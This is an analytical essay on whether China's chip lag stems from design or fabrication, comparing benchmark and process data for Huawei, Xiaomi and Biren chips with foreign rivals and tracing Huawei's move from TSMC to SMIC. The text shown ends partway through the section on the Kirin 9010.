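# Chip design capability versus fabrication capability in China's semiconductor lag

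## How chip making is divided between designer and factory

Making a computer chip takes two different kinds of work. Engineers design the chip, producing a set of files that describe every layer, and a factory then builds those layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Some companies do both. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Making Semiconductors* (2018) defines a company that only designs chips as a "fabless" firm and one that only manufactures them as a "foundry". Design took 53% of the industry's research and development spending in 2019, while wafer fabrication took 64% of its capital spending, according to BCG and SIA's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021). One factory for advanced logic chips costs around $20 billion.

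HiSilicon, the fabless arm of the Chinese phone and telecoms equipment maker Huawei, designs Huawei's Kirin phone chips, server processors and AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC pioneered the pure foundry and sells no chips under its own name, according to Siemens' *EDA foundry ecosystem solutions*. SMIC is the foundry with China's most advanced process. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined that process by cutting open a recent Kirin chip.

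In the autumn of 2020 Huawei put the Kirin 9000 into its Mate 40 phones. HiSilicon had designed the chip and TSMC had made it on its new 5 nm process, where the only other phone chip at the time was Apple's A14. By then US export rules had already stopped TSMC from making more. People commonly draw three claims from the episode:

1. Chinese chip design was near the frontier.
2. China's lag therefore lay in fabrication, and in the tools and materials that fabrication needs.
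3. Export controls therefore bite through fabrication.

HiSilicon designed the Kirin 9000 using processor cores from the British firm Arm and American design software, and TSMC manufactured it, so the chip alone doesn't show how much of the result was due to HiSilicon's own skill. Even if fabrication holds China back most, a government can restrict design software as well as factory tools.

### From specification to tape-out

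Huawei gave a timeline for an earlier chip, the Kirin 980 of 2018, which TSMC made on its 7 nm process. *HiSilicon Announces The Kirin 980* (Frumusanu, 2018) reports that the project began in 2015 with research into that process. Work on the individual blocks started in 2016, validation followed in 2017, and mass production began in the summer of 2018. Huawei's Benjamin Wang called it three years' work, according to The Register's *Huawei first to preview its 7nm phone SoC* (2018). That seems to be normal, since BCG and SIA say a modern phone processor takes hundreds of engineers several years to develop, and a flagship can cost more than $1 billion.

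The Kirin 980 is a system-on-chip, which puts processor cores, graphics, a memory controller, a camera processor and a modem on one piece of silicon. Planners first set targets for speed, power, area and cost. Architects then divide the chip into blocks and decide how many cores to include, how much fast memory (cache) to put beside them and how wide to make the links between blocks. Engineers then describe what each block does at every tick of the chip's clock, using a language that looks much like program code.

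The designer does all of this, but much of the chip's content comes from elsewhere. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate in *The EDA Primer* that only 20–30% of the code in most systems-on-chip is custom logic. The rest is older work or IP cores, ready-made blocks licensed from other firms. HiSilicon took the Kirin 980's main processor cores and graphics from Arm. Frumusanu thought this left HiSilicon dependent on its suppliers for graphics, where its two previous chips had done badly.

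Checking the code is the biggest job, and can take up to 70% of the effort on a project, according to Wong and colleagues. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the code into a physical layout. It converts the code into logic gates, places each gate, routes the wires between them and tests the result against the foundry's rules. The Kirin 980 has 6.9 billion transistors on less than 100 square millimetres, far too many to lay out by hand. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA grew out of the American firm Mentor Graphics. When the layout passes every check, the designer sends it to the foundry. Engineers call this step the tape-out because the files used to be sent on magnetic tape.

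### From tape-out to finished chip

The foundry turns the layout into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. Its machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a mask's pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, etch away whatever the film leaves bare, add impurities that change how the silicon conducts, and repeat the process for the next layer. BCG and SIA count 400 to 1,400 steps in all. They put the average time at about 12 weeks, and at 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Wong and colleagues give three to four months in one place and 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in another. These estimates don't quite agree, but they all fall between about two and five months.

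After fabrication, specialised firms, most of them in Taiwan and mainland China, often cut up the wafer, package the chips and test them. The trade association ECIA estimates that this takes four to eight weeks. Yinug's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* gives an estimate of up to six weeks, and up to 26 weeks in total from a customer's order to delivery.

A new chip takes longer to make than a repeat order. The first version rarely goes into production, and each correction can require a new set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars on an advanced process. Yinug adds around 24 weeks to perfect the chip's fabrication and raise output.

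A phone chip takes roughly three years to design and half a year to make. A designer that loses its foundry can expect new chips for at most half a year, plus whatever it has in stock. Some of its engineers may have already spent two years designing a chip that it now has no foundry to make.

### Why a design belongs to one process

The foundry gives chip designers a process design kit, a package of files that describes its manufacturing process in a form their software can use. The kit contains electrical models of the transistors, the delay of each gate when the transistors come out faster or slower than intended, and thousands of geometric rules, in manuals that can run past 1,000 pages.

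It also describes the standard cells, which matter most here. A standard cell is a ready-drawn logic gate or storage element of fixed height, and EDA software places these cells in rows. An advanced library holds tens of thousands of them. A layout that uses TSMC's cells is a set of shapes for TSMC's machines to print. Another foundry can reuse the architecture and the code but not the layout, because its cell heights, wire spacings and delays are different. Wong and colleagues describe replacing the cell library as the first step in moving a design and the one that causes the most rework.

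There is little good evidence on how long it takes to move a design to another foundry. Creative Strategies' *The Competitive Landscape in the Global Semiconductor Foundry Industry* gives an estimate from unnamed experts that major customers would need over a year, even under ideal circumstances, to port their designs to Intel's foundry. The estimate is undated and covers only one foundry, but it is plausible because the designer needs new cells, memory blocks and versions of the licensed IP cores, and then has to repeat all of the layout and checking. Some companies choose to take on the extra work. Tesla plans to have both TSMC and Samsung make its AI5 chip, in slightly different versions, because the two foundries "translate designs to physical form differently", as Elon Musk put it in Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*.

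A newcomer also gets the design kit later than a foundry's closest customers. Foundries release the kit in stages while they are still developing the process. According to Wong and colleagues, the closest customers get access three years or more before production, while ordinary customers first get access at version 0.5, the first with data from real silicon. For Intel's 18A process, early customers had version 0.3 in September 2022, the final version came in July 2024, and Intel's own first product followed in January 2026.

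A foundry's closest customers see its rules early and also help shape the process. Traditionally, process engineers finished a process and chip designers worked with the result. Under design-technology co-optimisation, the two sides tune the process and the cells together. The foundry tries a change to the transistors or the wiring rules, software lays out trial circuits with it, and the results go back to the process engineers. Apple, Nvidia and AMD work with TSMC this way on custom cells, which Wong and colleagues credit with improvements of as much as 15% over the standard library in performance, power and area.

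Before the export controls, HiSilicon was well placed to co-optimise its designs with TSMC's processes. Ahmad and Wagner describe Huawei as one of TSMC's largest customers, the only one on its first process with extreme ultraviolet lithography and among the first on 5 nm. A designer loses that position if it moves to another foundry. It can't take the recipe either, because even the closest customers never see the temperatures and etching chemistry behind the design kit. The quality of a Kirin chip from TSMC therefore partly reflects a joint effort, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. The same is true of Huawei's later chips from SMIC, since Ahmad and Wagner attribute the density of SMIC's latest process to co-optimisation as well as to what its machines can print.

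### Nodes, patterning and yield

Foundries release their processes in generations, or nodes, with names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm". The number once referred to the size of a transistor's gate but is now only a label, and two foundries' 7 nm processes can differ. Density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better way to compare processes. TSMC reported that its 5 nm process was 1.84 times as dense as its 7 nm process, which lets a designer fit far more cores and cache into the same area.

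Density depends largely on how finely the factory can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nm, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm. A single EUV exposure can print lines too fine for a single DUV exposure, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China. A factory without them has to build up one fine pattern through several DUV steps, a method called multi-patterning.

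In one common form, the factory prints a coarse set of ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the ridges, leaving two lines in place of each one. A second round makes four. Ahmad and Wagner infer from their cross-sections that SMIC uses ridges 128 nm apart to make transistor fins about 32 nm apart. The method works, and TSMC's 7 nm-class chips use a milder version of it. But each round adds process steps and makes the patterns harder to align, which raises the cost and the risk of defects.

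Defects lower the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work), especially for large chips. If defects fall at random and average one per ten square centimetres of wafer, a phone chip of one square centimetre has about a 90% chance of having none, while an AI chip of eight square centimetres has only about a 45% chance. Manufacturers recover some of the loss by switching off a faulty core and selling the chip as a slower model. Yield has a large effect on what each chip costs and how many a factory can deliver, but speed tests on a finished phone don't measure it.

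### Speed, and a test for the binding constraint

For a single processor core there is a simple identity:

speed = performance per clock × clock frequency

A core's speed is the work it does per clock cycle (performance per clock) multiplied by the number of cycles per second (frequency). According to Ahmad and Wagner, Apple's M1 core from 2020 does 35% more integer work per clock than the fastest core in Huawei's Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes, and is 57% faster overall at similar power. The M1's clock must therefore run about 16% faster (1.57 / 1.35 ≈ 1.16).

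Attributing the 35% to design and the 16% to fabrication is a reasonable first guess. Two cores made on the same process can differ greatly in performance per clock, and Ahmad and Wagner treat a per-clock gain without a higher frequency as a gain in design. But cores that do more per cycle tend to be wider, with larger caches and deeper buffers. These features require more transistors, and a denser process fits more of them in the same area.

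Clock frequency depends mostly on the manufacturing process and partly on the design. The slowest signal path in the design limits the frequency. If that path takes 0.2 nanoseconds, the clock can't run faster than 5 GHz. Better transistors and wires raise this limit. A higher voltage does too, but it produces more heat, and a phone can't get rid of much heat. A process that reaches a given frequency at a lower voltage therefore has an advantage. Designers can also raise the limit by splitting a slow path over two cycles or moving its gates closer together, so a low clock speed is evidence of a weaker process but not proof.

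The claim that China's lag lies in fabrication means that fabrication is the binding constraint, the input whose improvement would raise the result most if all others stayed fixed. One way to test this is to imagine two changes to a Chinese chip. In the first, the foundry stays the same but receives the best design that anyone in the world could produce for its process. In the second, the designer stays the same but uses the best foundry. If the second change improves the chip more, the binding constraint is fabrication rather than design.

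What holds a company's chips back can change quickly, even when it stays with one foundry. TSMC made HiSilicon's Kirin 960 and Kirin 970 about a year apart. The 960 used a 16 nm process, while its main rivals in that generation used 10 nm. The 970 used 10 nm, but HiSilicon couldn't get Arm's newest processor core into it, and Qualcomm's competing chip had that core. Frumusanu blames the process for the 960's problems and the licensed cores for the 970's, along with weak graphics in both.

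A better processor core might make a phone faster without increasing the number of working chips the factory produces, so design could be the main limit on speed while fabrication is the main limit on supply.

Nobody can cleanly separate the effects of design and fabrication, because moving a chip to a new foundry requires a new layout. Huawei's move from TSMC's 5 nm process to SMIC probably comes closest to a clean test, because Huawei designed the chips made at both foundries. But it also replaced Arm's processor cores and graphics with its own in the SMIC chips.

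## Chinese designs made on the best foreign processes

Comparing chips that different companies designed for the same process is a better way to judge design than looking at Huawei's move to SMIC, which changed the foundry but not the designer. Chips made on the same process have nearly identical transistors, so most of the differences between them come from design. TSMC has made chips for HiSilicon, the phone maker Xiaomi and the AI chip start-up Biren on the processes that Apple, Qualcomm or Nvidia used, or on closely related ones.

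Samsung's Galaxy S21 Ultra illustrates the method well because Samsung sold it with two different chips, Qualcomm's Snapdragon 888 and its own Exynos 2100. Both have Arm's Cortex-X1 as their fastest core, and Samsung makes both on its 5 nm process, 5LPE. *The Snapdragon 888 vs The Exynos 2100* (Frumusanu, 2021) compared them using a standard set of processor tests. The Snapdragon was 5.1% faster on integer work and 1.6% faster on floating-point work while drawing 10% less power. Since the cores and the process were the same, AnandTech, the hardware site that ran the tests, attributed the Exynos's higher power draw to weaker physical design at Samsung.

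The method isn't precise, because chips from one production line vary. Frumusanu happened to get a poor Exynos, which overheated so easily that he put the phone in a freezer to measure its peak speed. A second Exynos phone with a better chip did somewhat better, but still clearly worse than the Snapdragon. Variation between chips could explain a gap of a few percent between two phones, but probably not a gap of 30%.

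### What HiSilicon put into the Kirin 9000

The Kirin 9000 has 15.3 billion transistors, 30% more than the 11.8 billion in Apple's A14 (Frumusanu, 2020, *Huawei Announces Mate 40 Series*). Some of the difference comes from the 5G modem, which HiSilicon built into the chip, while its high-end rivals at the time used a separate modem chip. Apple had no modem of its own and bought Qualcomm's.

Much of the rest went to graphics. HiSilicon used 24 of Arm's Mali-G78 graphics cores, the most the design allows, up from 16 cores of an older type in its previous flagship. Frumusanu hadn't expected this from a company that usually kept its chips cheap. The A14 measures 88 mm² and has 134 million transistors per square millimetre, according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple's A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²*. At that density, the Kirin would measure about 114 mm².

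Huawei also sold a Kirin 9000E with 22 graphics cores and one large AI core instead of two. Frumusanu thought this was a way to use chips with a faulty block. Phone chip companies rarely do that, and usually sort their chips by how much power they draw.

A high transistor count shows that a company can manage and pay for a complicated chip. Determining whether HiSilicon used the transistors well required measuring the phone, and by then the US rules had already ended production.

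### Processor speed and power

The Kirin's fastest core was an Arm Cortex-A77, a generation behind the Cortex-X1 in the Snapdragon 888 and Exynos 2100. Frumusanu found that at equal clock speeds the X1 was 23.8% faster than the A77 on integer work and 29.2% faster on floating-point work. HiSilicon ran its A77 at 3.13 GHz, about 10% above the Snapdragon 888's 2.84 GHz, which would close a little under half of the integer gap.

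The Kirin still kept up with the newer chips in "quite a few of the workloads". Frumusanu credits its clock speed and an "outstanding memory subsystem", meaning the caches, links and controllers that feed data to the cores. The chip designer mostly chooses these even when the cores come from Arm, so the result is good evidence of HiSilicon's skill.

The clock speed is weaker evidence, because Qualcomm had already run the same core almost as fast in the Snapdragon 865+, on TSMC's older 7 nm process.

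The Kirin also used much less power than the two Samsung-made chips, mostly because of TSMC's manufacturing. Huawei promised 25% better processor efficiency than the Snapdragon 865+. Frumusanu attributed most of that gain to the new process, because the two chips have almost the same cores at similar speeds. This comparison reverses the earlier method by holding the design roughly constant to isolate the effect of fabrication.

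Samsung's process also gave HiSilicon an advantage in the comparison. The middle cores of the Snapdragon 888 drew about 24% more power than those of the Snapdragon 865, although Arm had expected the newer core to draw 4% less. Doubled cache may account for part of the increase. Frumusanu attributed the rest to Samsung's 5LPE process, which he thought was worse at high clock speeds than even TSMC's 7 nm process.

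Only Apple's A14 shared TSMC's N5 process with the Kirin. AnandTech thought Qualcomm was "nowhere near in closing the gap" with Apple's chips. The Kirin roughly kept up with Qualcomm, so it was also well behind Apple in processor speed, even though the Kirin and the A14 came out in the same year on the same process.

### Graphics on the same process as Apple

Both N5 chips have graphics power measurements. Frumusanu ran a demanding test scene called Aztec High and recorded frames per second and the phone's power use. A phone starts such a test at peak speed, heats up, and then throttles, lowering its clock until it can get rid of the heat. Huawei's power-save mode caps the graphics clock from the start.

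| Chip and state | Process | Frames per second | Power (W) | Frames per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A14, throttled | TSMC N5 | 28.36 | 3.91 | 7.24 |
| Kirin 9000, power-save | TSMC N5 | 23.71 | 3.35 | 7.07 |
| A13, throttled | TSMC N7P (7 nm) | 26.14 | 3.83 | 6.82 |
| Snapdragon 888, throttled | Samsung 5LPE | 18.94 | 2.81 | 6.71 |
| A14, peak | TSMC N5 | 37.40 | 5.57 | 6.64 |
| Kirin 9000, throttled | TSMC N5 | 27.37 | 5.39 | 5.07 |
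| Exynos 2100, throttled | Samsung 5LPE | 18.55 | 3.73 | 4.96 |
| Kirin 9000, peak | TSMC N5 | 37.22 | 8.53 | 4.36 |

At peak, the Kirin matched the A14's frame rate but used 53% more power. No phone can sustain the Kirin's 8.53 W, and Frumusanu called HiSilicon's decision to allow that much "a very bad choice". He criticized Qualcomm and Samsung just as harshly for doing the same a few months later.

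The Kirin compares better in power-save mode, where it was nearly as efficient as the throttled A14, though at a lower frame rate. Linear interpolation between the Kirin's power-save and throttled results gives a crude estimate of about 25 frames per second at the A14's 3.91 W, which puts Apple roughly 15% ahead at equal power. Aztec High was also one of the Kirin's better tests. In T-Rex, an older scene, the A14 led by 29%, producing 260 frames per second at 4.08 W against the Kirin's 202 at 4.10 W.

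Apple's A13 is perhaps the least favorable comparison for HiSilicon. It came out a year earlier than the Kirin, on a 7 nm process rather than N5. In Aztec High it was about as efficient as the Kirin at its best, and in T-Rex it was clearly more efficient. By this measure, Apple's lead in graphics design was worth about as much as the move from 7 nm to N5.

The Exynos 2100 used the same Mali-G78 design as the Kirin but had ten fewer cores. In power-save mode, the Kirin delivered 28% more frames than the throttled Exynos while using 10% less power. Frumusanu credits both the Kirin's larger graphics unit and TSMC's process. HiSilicon's choice of a larger unit was sensible, since many cores at a low clock need less power than a few at a high clock. But this approach requires a process dense enough to fit all the cores.

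Software complicates graphics tests too. In Notebookcheck's *Huawei Mate 40 Pro review*, the phone scored 17% higher than the iPhone 12 Pro in the graphics part of one 3DMark test, but the iPhone scored 79% higher in an older 3DMark test. When the reviewers switched to Vulkan, a newer graphics programming interface, the Kirin's physics score fell below its predecessor's. They blamed poor drivers. The company that designs a chip is responsible for getting its drivers written, although they are not part of the chip's layout or fabrication.

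### How much of this was HiSilicon's own work?

Arm designed the Kirin 9000's processor and graphics cores. Yole Group lists four Cortex-A77s, four smaller Cortex-A55s and the Mali-G78, along with Huawei's own Da Vinci AI unit. A sceptic could say the chip mainly demonstrates British design and Taiwanese manufacturing.

TechInsights' *Qualcomm Snapdragon 888 in the Xiaomi Mi 11* offers the partial reply that Qualcomm, Apple and HiSilicon all build on blocks from Arm. That's too broad for Apple, which licenses Arm's instruction set (the list of commands a processor understands) but designs its own cores. Qualcomm also designs its own graphics. But in early 2021 Qualcomm and Samsung both licensed their processor cores from Arm, so licensing gave HiSilicon no advantage over them in the processor tests. HiSilicon had the older core, because its product cycle rarely lined up with Arm's releases.

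I think the objection succeeds in narrowing the claim.

 

HiSilicon could take the same design blocks as its rivals, combine them with its own modem and AI unit, and lay out a chip of comparable quality on a brand-new process. The Kirin 9000 doesn't show that HiSilicon could design a processor core as good as Apple's. Huawei has since replaced Arm's designs with its own TaiShan processor cores and Maleoon graphics, as Notebookcheck notes of the Kirin 9030. However, Tom's Hardware puts that chip's fastest core near Arm's 2021 Cortex-X2 in performance per clock.

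Huawei's early access to TSMC's N5 process could explain part of its lead over chips from Samsung's factories, but it can't explain much in the comparison with the A14, because Apple had the same kind of access. American design software doesn't explain the differences between the companies' chips, since Apple and Qualcomm relied on it too, but it matters a great deal for what China could do alone.

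This evidence comes from one company, though. HiSilicon was unusually rich and experienced, and it might have been the only company in China able to do this.

### Xiaomi's XRING chips

Xiaomi lacked the standing Huawei had at TSMC. It launched the XRING O1, its first high-end phone processor, in May 2025. By August 2026 it had sold only about 150,000 phones with the chip, according to unnamed sources in AsiaOne's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, partners with TSMC for production, sources say* (2026). Tablets and watches brought the total to just over a million devices. A customer that small probably had little say in how TSMC tuned its process.

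TechInsights' *Xiaomi Xring 01 SoC Floorplan Analysis* (2025) confirms from a teardown that TSMC made Xiaomi's O1 on N3E, its second 3 nm process. Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite and the Dimensity 9400 from Taiwan's MediaTek also use N3E. In the tests for Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi Xring O1*, the chip's processor was slightly faster than the Dimensity's and slightly slower than the Snapdragon's. The O1 scored 2,766 on one core and 8,843 on all cores in Geekbench 6, a common processor test. Notebookcheck found the Snapdragon about 9% faster on one core and 4% faster on all cores.

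The Dimensity is the fairer comparison because MediaTek also gets its cores from Arm, while Qualcomm by then designed its own. A newcomer that roughly equals MediaTek with the same process and core supplier has a competent design team.

Xiaomi did less of the work itself than HiSilicon had. Raphael's *Xiaomi’s New Self-Developed Silicon Powered by Arm Marks a 15-year Alliance Milestone* says the O1 uses Arm's processor cluster, graphics and even the interconnect that ties the blocks together. Raphael, who works for Arm, credits Xiaomi with "excellent back-end and system-level design", meaning the physical layout and the way the parts fit together. The modem is a separate MediaTek chip, according to TechInsights' *Xiaomi Unveils XRING O1 in Flagship 15S Pro*, which also reports Xiaomi's denial that the O1 is just a renamed Arm reference design.

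The XRING O3 followed in August 2026. TSMC makes it on N3P, an improved 3 nm process. It has 24 billion transistors on 133 mm², up from 109 mm² for the O1, and ten processor cores, all from Arm's C1 family. Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi launches XRing O3, claims it is the fastest smartphone SoC* gives Xiaomi's own Geekbench 6 scores as 3,945 on one core and 15,221 on all cores.

Independent results are lower but still good. Notebookcheck's *Xring O3 outperforms the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5* (2026) reports that a Chinese reviewer got a single-core score of 3,699 and a multi-core score of 14,350 from a Xiaomi tablet on sale to the public. The single-core score is level with those of Qualcomm's and Apple's flagships of the previous autumn, and the multi-core score is well ahead of theirs. The median scores in Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi Xring O3* are about 3,400 and 12,600, well below the launch figures.

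Much of the O3's multi-core lead comes from more cores and higher power use. Gizchina's *Xiaomi's Custom Xring O3 Chip Benchmark Leak* (2026) reports that in Geekerwan's tests on a development board, the chip needed over 20 W to reach 15,000 points. At power levels more suitable for a phone, it scored about 12,000, the same as the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5.

Geekerwan also found the O3 faster and more efficient than MediaTek's Dimensity 9500. Both chips use the N3P process and Arm's C1 cores, so this is about as close as any comparison gets to isolating the design teams' work, though the Chinese team had about a year longer to work with the process.

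The O3's biggest lead is in graphics. It scored 4,658 in a 3DMark test, 47% higher than the Snapdragon's 3,163. A good part of that lead comes from Arm's new graphics design, the Mali-G2 Ultra, which Xiaomi used and none of those rivals had. Xiaomi also made the chip large. According to KOCPC's *Xiaomi XRING O3 In-Depth Review by Geekerwan*, the O3 is larger than the Snapdragon even though only the Snapdragon includes a modem.

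HiSilicon had done much the same with the Kirin 9000. A company that puts its chip in a few expensive devices can afford to make the chip large, and AsiaOne's sources said the target for the O3's folding phone was 200,000 to 300,000 units. Qualcomm has to sell its chips at a profit to other phone makers. The O3 is therefore strong evidence that Xiaomi can design a fast chip, but weaker evidence that it can do so as economically as Qualcomm.

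The comparison will also be useful only for a short time. The next flagships from Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek were due to move to TSMC's 2 nm process, according to Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi's Xring O3 demolishes the competition in early performance tests*. Any lead they gain over the O3 will again reflect fabrication as well as design.

### AI chips from Huawei and Biren

Chinese companies also designed large AI chips for TSMC's processes. The most widely quoted figures for these chips are the makers' own peak ratings, the number of calculations a chip could do per second if all its arithmetic units were always busy. The ratings below are in teraflops (trillions of operations per second) for 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training AI models.

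| Chip | Designer | Announced | TSMC process | Peak 16-bit teraflops | Maximum power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | Nvidia | 2017 | 12 nm | 125 | 300 |
| Ascend 910 | Huawei | 2018, launched 2019 | 7 nm-class, with EUV | 256 | 310 |
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 | 7 nm | 312 | 400 |
| BR100 | Biren | 2022 | 7 nm | 1,024 | 550 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 5 nm-class | 989 | 700 |

When Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in August 2019, the chip had twice the rated speed of Nvidia's best AI chip, the V100, at about the same power. But the V100 was two years old and was made on a much older process, so the comparison doesn't separate design from fabrication, and neither does the Kirin's lead over the Exynos.

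The A100 is a better match. Nvidia announced it nine months after Huawei launched the Ascend 910, and TSMC made it on a similar process. It was rated 22% faster than the Ascend 910 and drew 29% more power, so the Ascend 910 had slightly better rated performance per watt. The two designs were close on these ratings, but the A100 could do more kinds of work, including the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulations need, and it had far more mature software.

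The performance figures for Biren's BR100 chip look almost too good. Biren started in Shanghai in 2019, and its founders included former employees of Nvidia, Alibaba and other technology companies. In 2022 it announced the BR100, with 77 billion transistors and more than three times the A100's rated speed on the same class of process. That speed would also put it level with the H100, even though the H100 uses a newer process.

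The BR100's higher rating comes partly from its size and power, since it has about 40% more transistors than the A100 and a power limit almost 40% higher. Biren also left out 64-bit arithmetic to make room for the matrix units that AI models use. Even per transistor, though, its rating is more than double the A100's. Biren probably filled the chip with more arithmetic units than its memory and software could easily keep busy, since a new company is unlikely to have been twice as good as Nvidia at chip design. Buyers had little chance to find out, because Biren lost access to TSMC about two months after the announcement.

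The BR100 therefore shows that a Chinese start-up could complete a very large and complicated design for a 7 nm process. It is much weaker evidence of how fast the chip would have been in ordinary use.

### From phone chips to AI accelerators

Phone chips have been tested much more thoroughly than AI chips, and they are a partial guide to Chinese design in general because some of the skill carries over. Both kinds of chip need good physical layout, low power per calculation and a memory system that keeps the arithmetic units supplied. The Kirin 9000's memory system did this well.

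The AI unit in the Kirin 9000 belongs to the same Da Vinci family as the cores in the Ascend 910. AnandTech couldn't compare AI units in its 2021 tests because the software for those in Samsung's phones wasn't ready.

A company could design an excellent phone chip without having solved several other problems that AI accelerators pose. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts and depends on stacks of very fast memory mounted beside the processor. Training a large model takes thousands of accelerators working together, so the links between chips can matter as much as the chips. Programmers also need compilers and libraries that make good use of the hardware, and Nvidia had a head start of more than a decade in developing them.

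Defects also waste far more of each wafer for an AI chip designer, because AI chips are much larger than phone chips. Xiaomi's phone chip covers 133 mm², while Nvidia's A100 covers 826 mm². The number of spare cores the designer has to include depends on the foundry.

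## Huawei's chips before and after the move from TSMC to SMIC

Huawei's flagship phone chips come close to a natural experiment. TSMC made the Kirin 9000 in 2020, and SMIC has made its successors since 2023.

In the three years it took Huawei to change foundries, it also switched to its own cores and lost access to American design software. These changes didn't all happen at once, so comparing each chip with the one before it separates the effects of design and fabrication better than comparing the first chip with the last. The Kirin 9010 and 9020 used new designs on an old process, and the 9030 mostly put an existing design on a new process.

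| Chip | Released | Process | Area (mm²) | Estimated transistor budget (Kirin 9000 = 100) | Fastest core | Clock (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000 | October 2020 | TSMC N5 | 105 | 100 | Arm Cortex-A77 | 3.13 |
| Kirin 9000S | August 2023 | SMIC N+2 | 107 | 69 | Huawei TaiShan | 2.62 |
| Kirin 9010 | April 2024 | SMIC N+2 | about 119 | 76 | Huawei TaiShan | 2.30 |
| Kirin 9020 | late 2024 | SMIC N+2 | 137 | 88 | Huawei TaiShan | 2.50 |
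| Kirin 9030 Pro | late 2025 | SMIC N+3 | about 140 | 110 | Huawei TaiShan | 2.75 |

TechInsights measured the first two areas. The 9010's area follows from figures in the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall*, which reports that the 9020 is 136.6 mm², 15% larger than its predecessor.

The transistor budgets are rough estimates, made by multiplying each chip's area by a transistor density based on Ahmad and Wagner. They measured N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre and put TSMC's N5 at about 138 million. N+3 reduced both the cell height and the gate spacing of N+2 by 9.5%, which implies about 93 million for N+2. The estimates don't account for parts of a chip that shrink less than logic does, such as memory and radio circuits.

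### What the Kirin 9000S lost and kept

Huawei doesn't disclose how its chips are made, so TechInsights bought a Mate 60 Pro and measured the spacing of the gates, fins and wires in its chip. The features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process and coarser than those of a 5 nm process. In *Huawei Strikes Back*, Hutcheson put the chip two to two and a half generations behind Apple's and Samsung's.

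The 9000S was almost exactly as large as the Kirin 9000 but had room for only about two thirds as many transistors. Huawei cut the AI unit from two large cores and one small core to one of each. Ahmad and Wagner think it did this to save area.

Graphics performance also fell. PhoneArena's *Huawei's 2020 Kirin 9000 outperforms the new Kirin 9000s in head-to-head battle* reports that the Kirin 9000s scored 200,982 for graphics in AnTuTu, a general phone benchmark, while the older chip scored 315,801. In 3DMark's Wild Life test, the older chip was 20% faster.

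The processor did much better. The 9000S scored 1,315 on one core in Geekbench 6, against 1,259 for the Kirin 9000, even though its clock was 16% slower. Based on score divided by clock speed, Huawei's new core did about 25% more work per cycle than the Arm core it replaced, close to the 24% that Arm itself had gained with the Cortex-X1.

So Huawei lost clock speed in the move and made up for it with a better core. With all cores in use, the new chip was 17% faster, perhaps because each TaiShan core can run two threads at once. The Chinese testers at Geekerwan found that this feature increased performance by 21.8% and power consumption by 24.2%, according to Gizchina's *Kirin 9000S CPU-GPU Performance Breakdown* (2023).

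The Kirin 9000S's main weakness was power consumption. Its big core was slower than the Cortex-X1 in the Snapdragon 888 but drew about 1 W more, and the phone used nearly 13 W with the processor at full load. Geekerwan rated the processor as more efficient than the Snapdragon 888's, but less efficient than the Kirin 9000's or the Snapdragon 865's. TSMC had made the Snapdragon 865 on a 7 nm process, so the node name can't explain why the 865 was more efficient than the 9000S. In one game, the 9000S used 7.0 W to run at 52 frames per second, while the Kirin 9000 reached 54 at 5.8 W. In another, the 9000S was slightly faster and used slightly less power.

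Other testers got worse results. HotHardware's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro With Kirin 9000S Tested* shows the phone scoring below a 2020 Snapdragon 865 phone in Geekbench 6. TrendForce found two clusters of Geekbench results, one near the Snapdragon 888 and one near the newer Snapdragon 8+ Gen 1, and suspected that the chip came in different versions. The 4% gain in single-core speed could easily be noise, but the loss in graphics performance is too large to be noise.

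Huawei's modem doesn't seem to have got any worse. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, judged it on par with Qualcomm's best.

### The same Arm core at two foundries

The 9000S still had four small Arm cores, the Cortex-A510. Qualcomm used the same core in its Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which Samsung made on its 4 nm 4LPX process, so SMIC and Samsung can be compared directly.

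Patel and colleagues found that the two versions of the A510 were "effectively on par" in performance and power. In Geekerwan's tests, SMIC's version was slightly more efficient. This was surprising in 2023, since SMIC had no EUV machines and its process was nominally more than a generation behind. Patel and colleagues concluded that N+2 was better than most people in the West realized.

The tie was real, but it doesn't show that N+2 was anywhere near TSMC's N5. Samsung's processes were weak at the time, as the Snapdragon 888 had already shown, and Patel and colleagues partly attributed the tie to Samsung's poor yield. The small cores also ran at only 1.5 GHz, where slower transistors matter less than they do in a big core. And although Arm designed the core, each company chose its cache and did its own layout.

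Patel and colleagues also expected Huawei and SMIC to have a "true 5nm based chip" in 2025 or 2026, and thought a process with over 130 million transistors per square millimetre was possible without EUV. SMIC's next process arrived in 2025, but with 113 million per square millimetre. Nobody can repeat the A510 test on it, because Huawei had by then dropped Arm's small cores. Notebookcheck's *HiSilicon Kirin 9020* lists only HiSilicon's own cores in that chip.

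### New designs on an unchanged process

The Kirin 9010 is the best evidence of what Huawei's designers could do without a newer manufacturing process, because SMIC made it on N+2, like its predecessor. The chip appeared in the Pura 70 phones in April 2024, and Fortune (2024) reports that TechInsights found it there.

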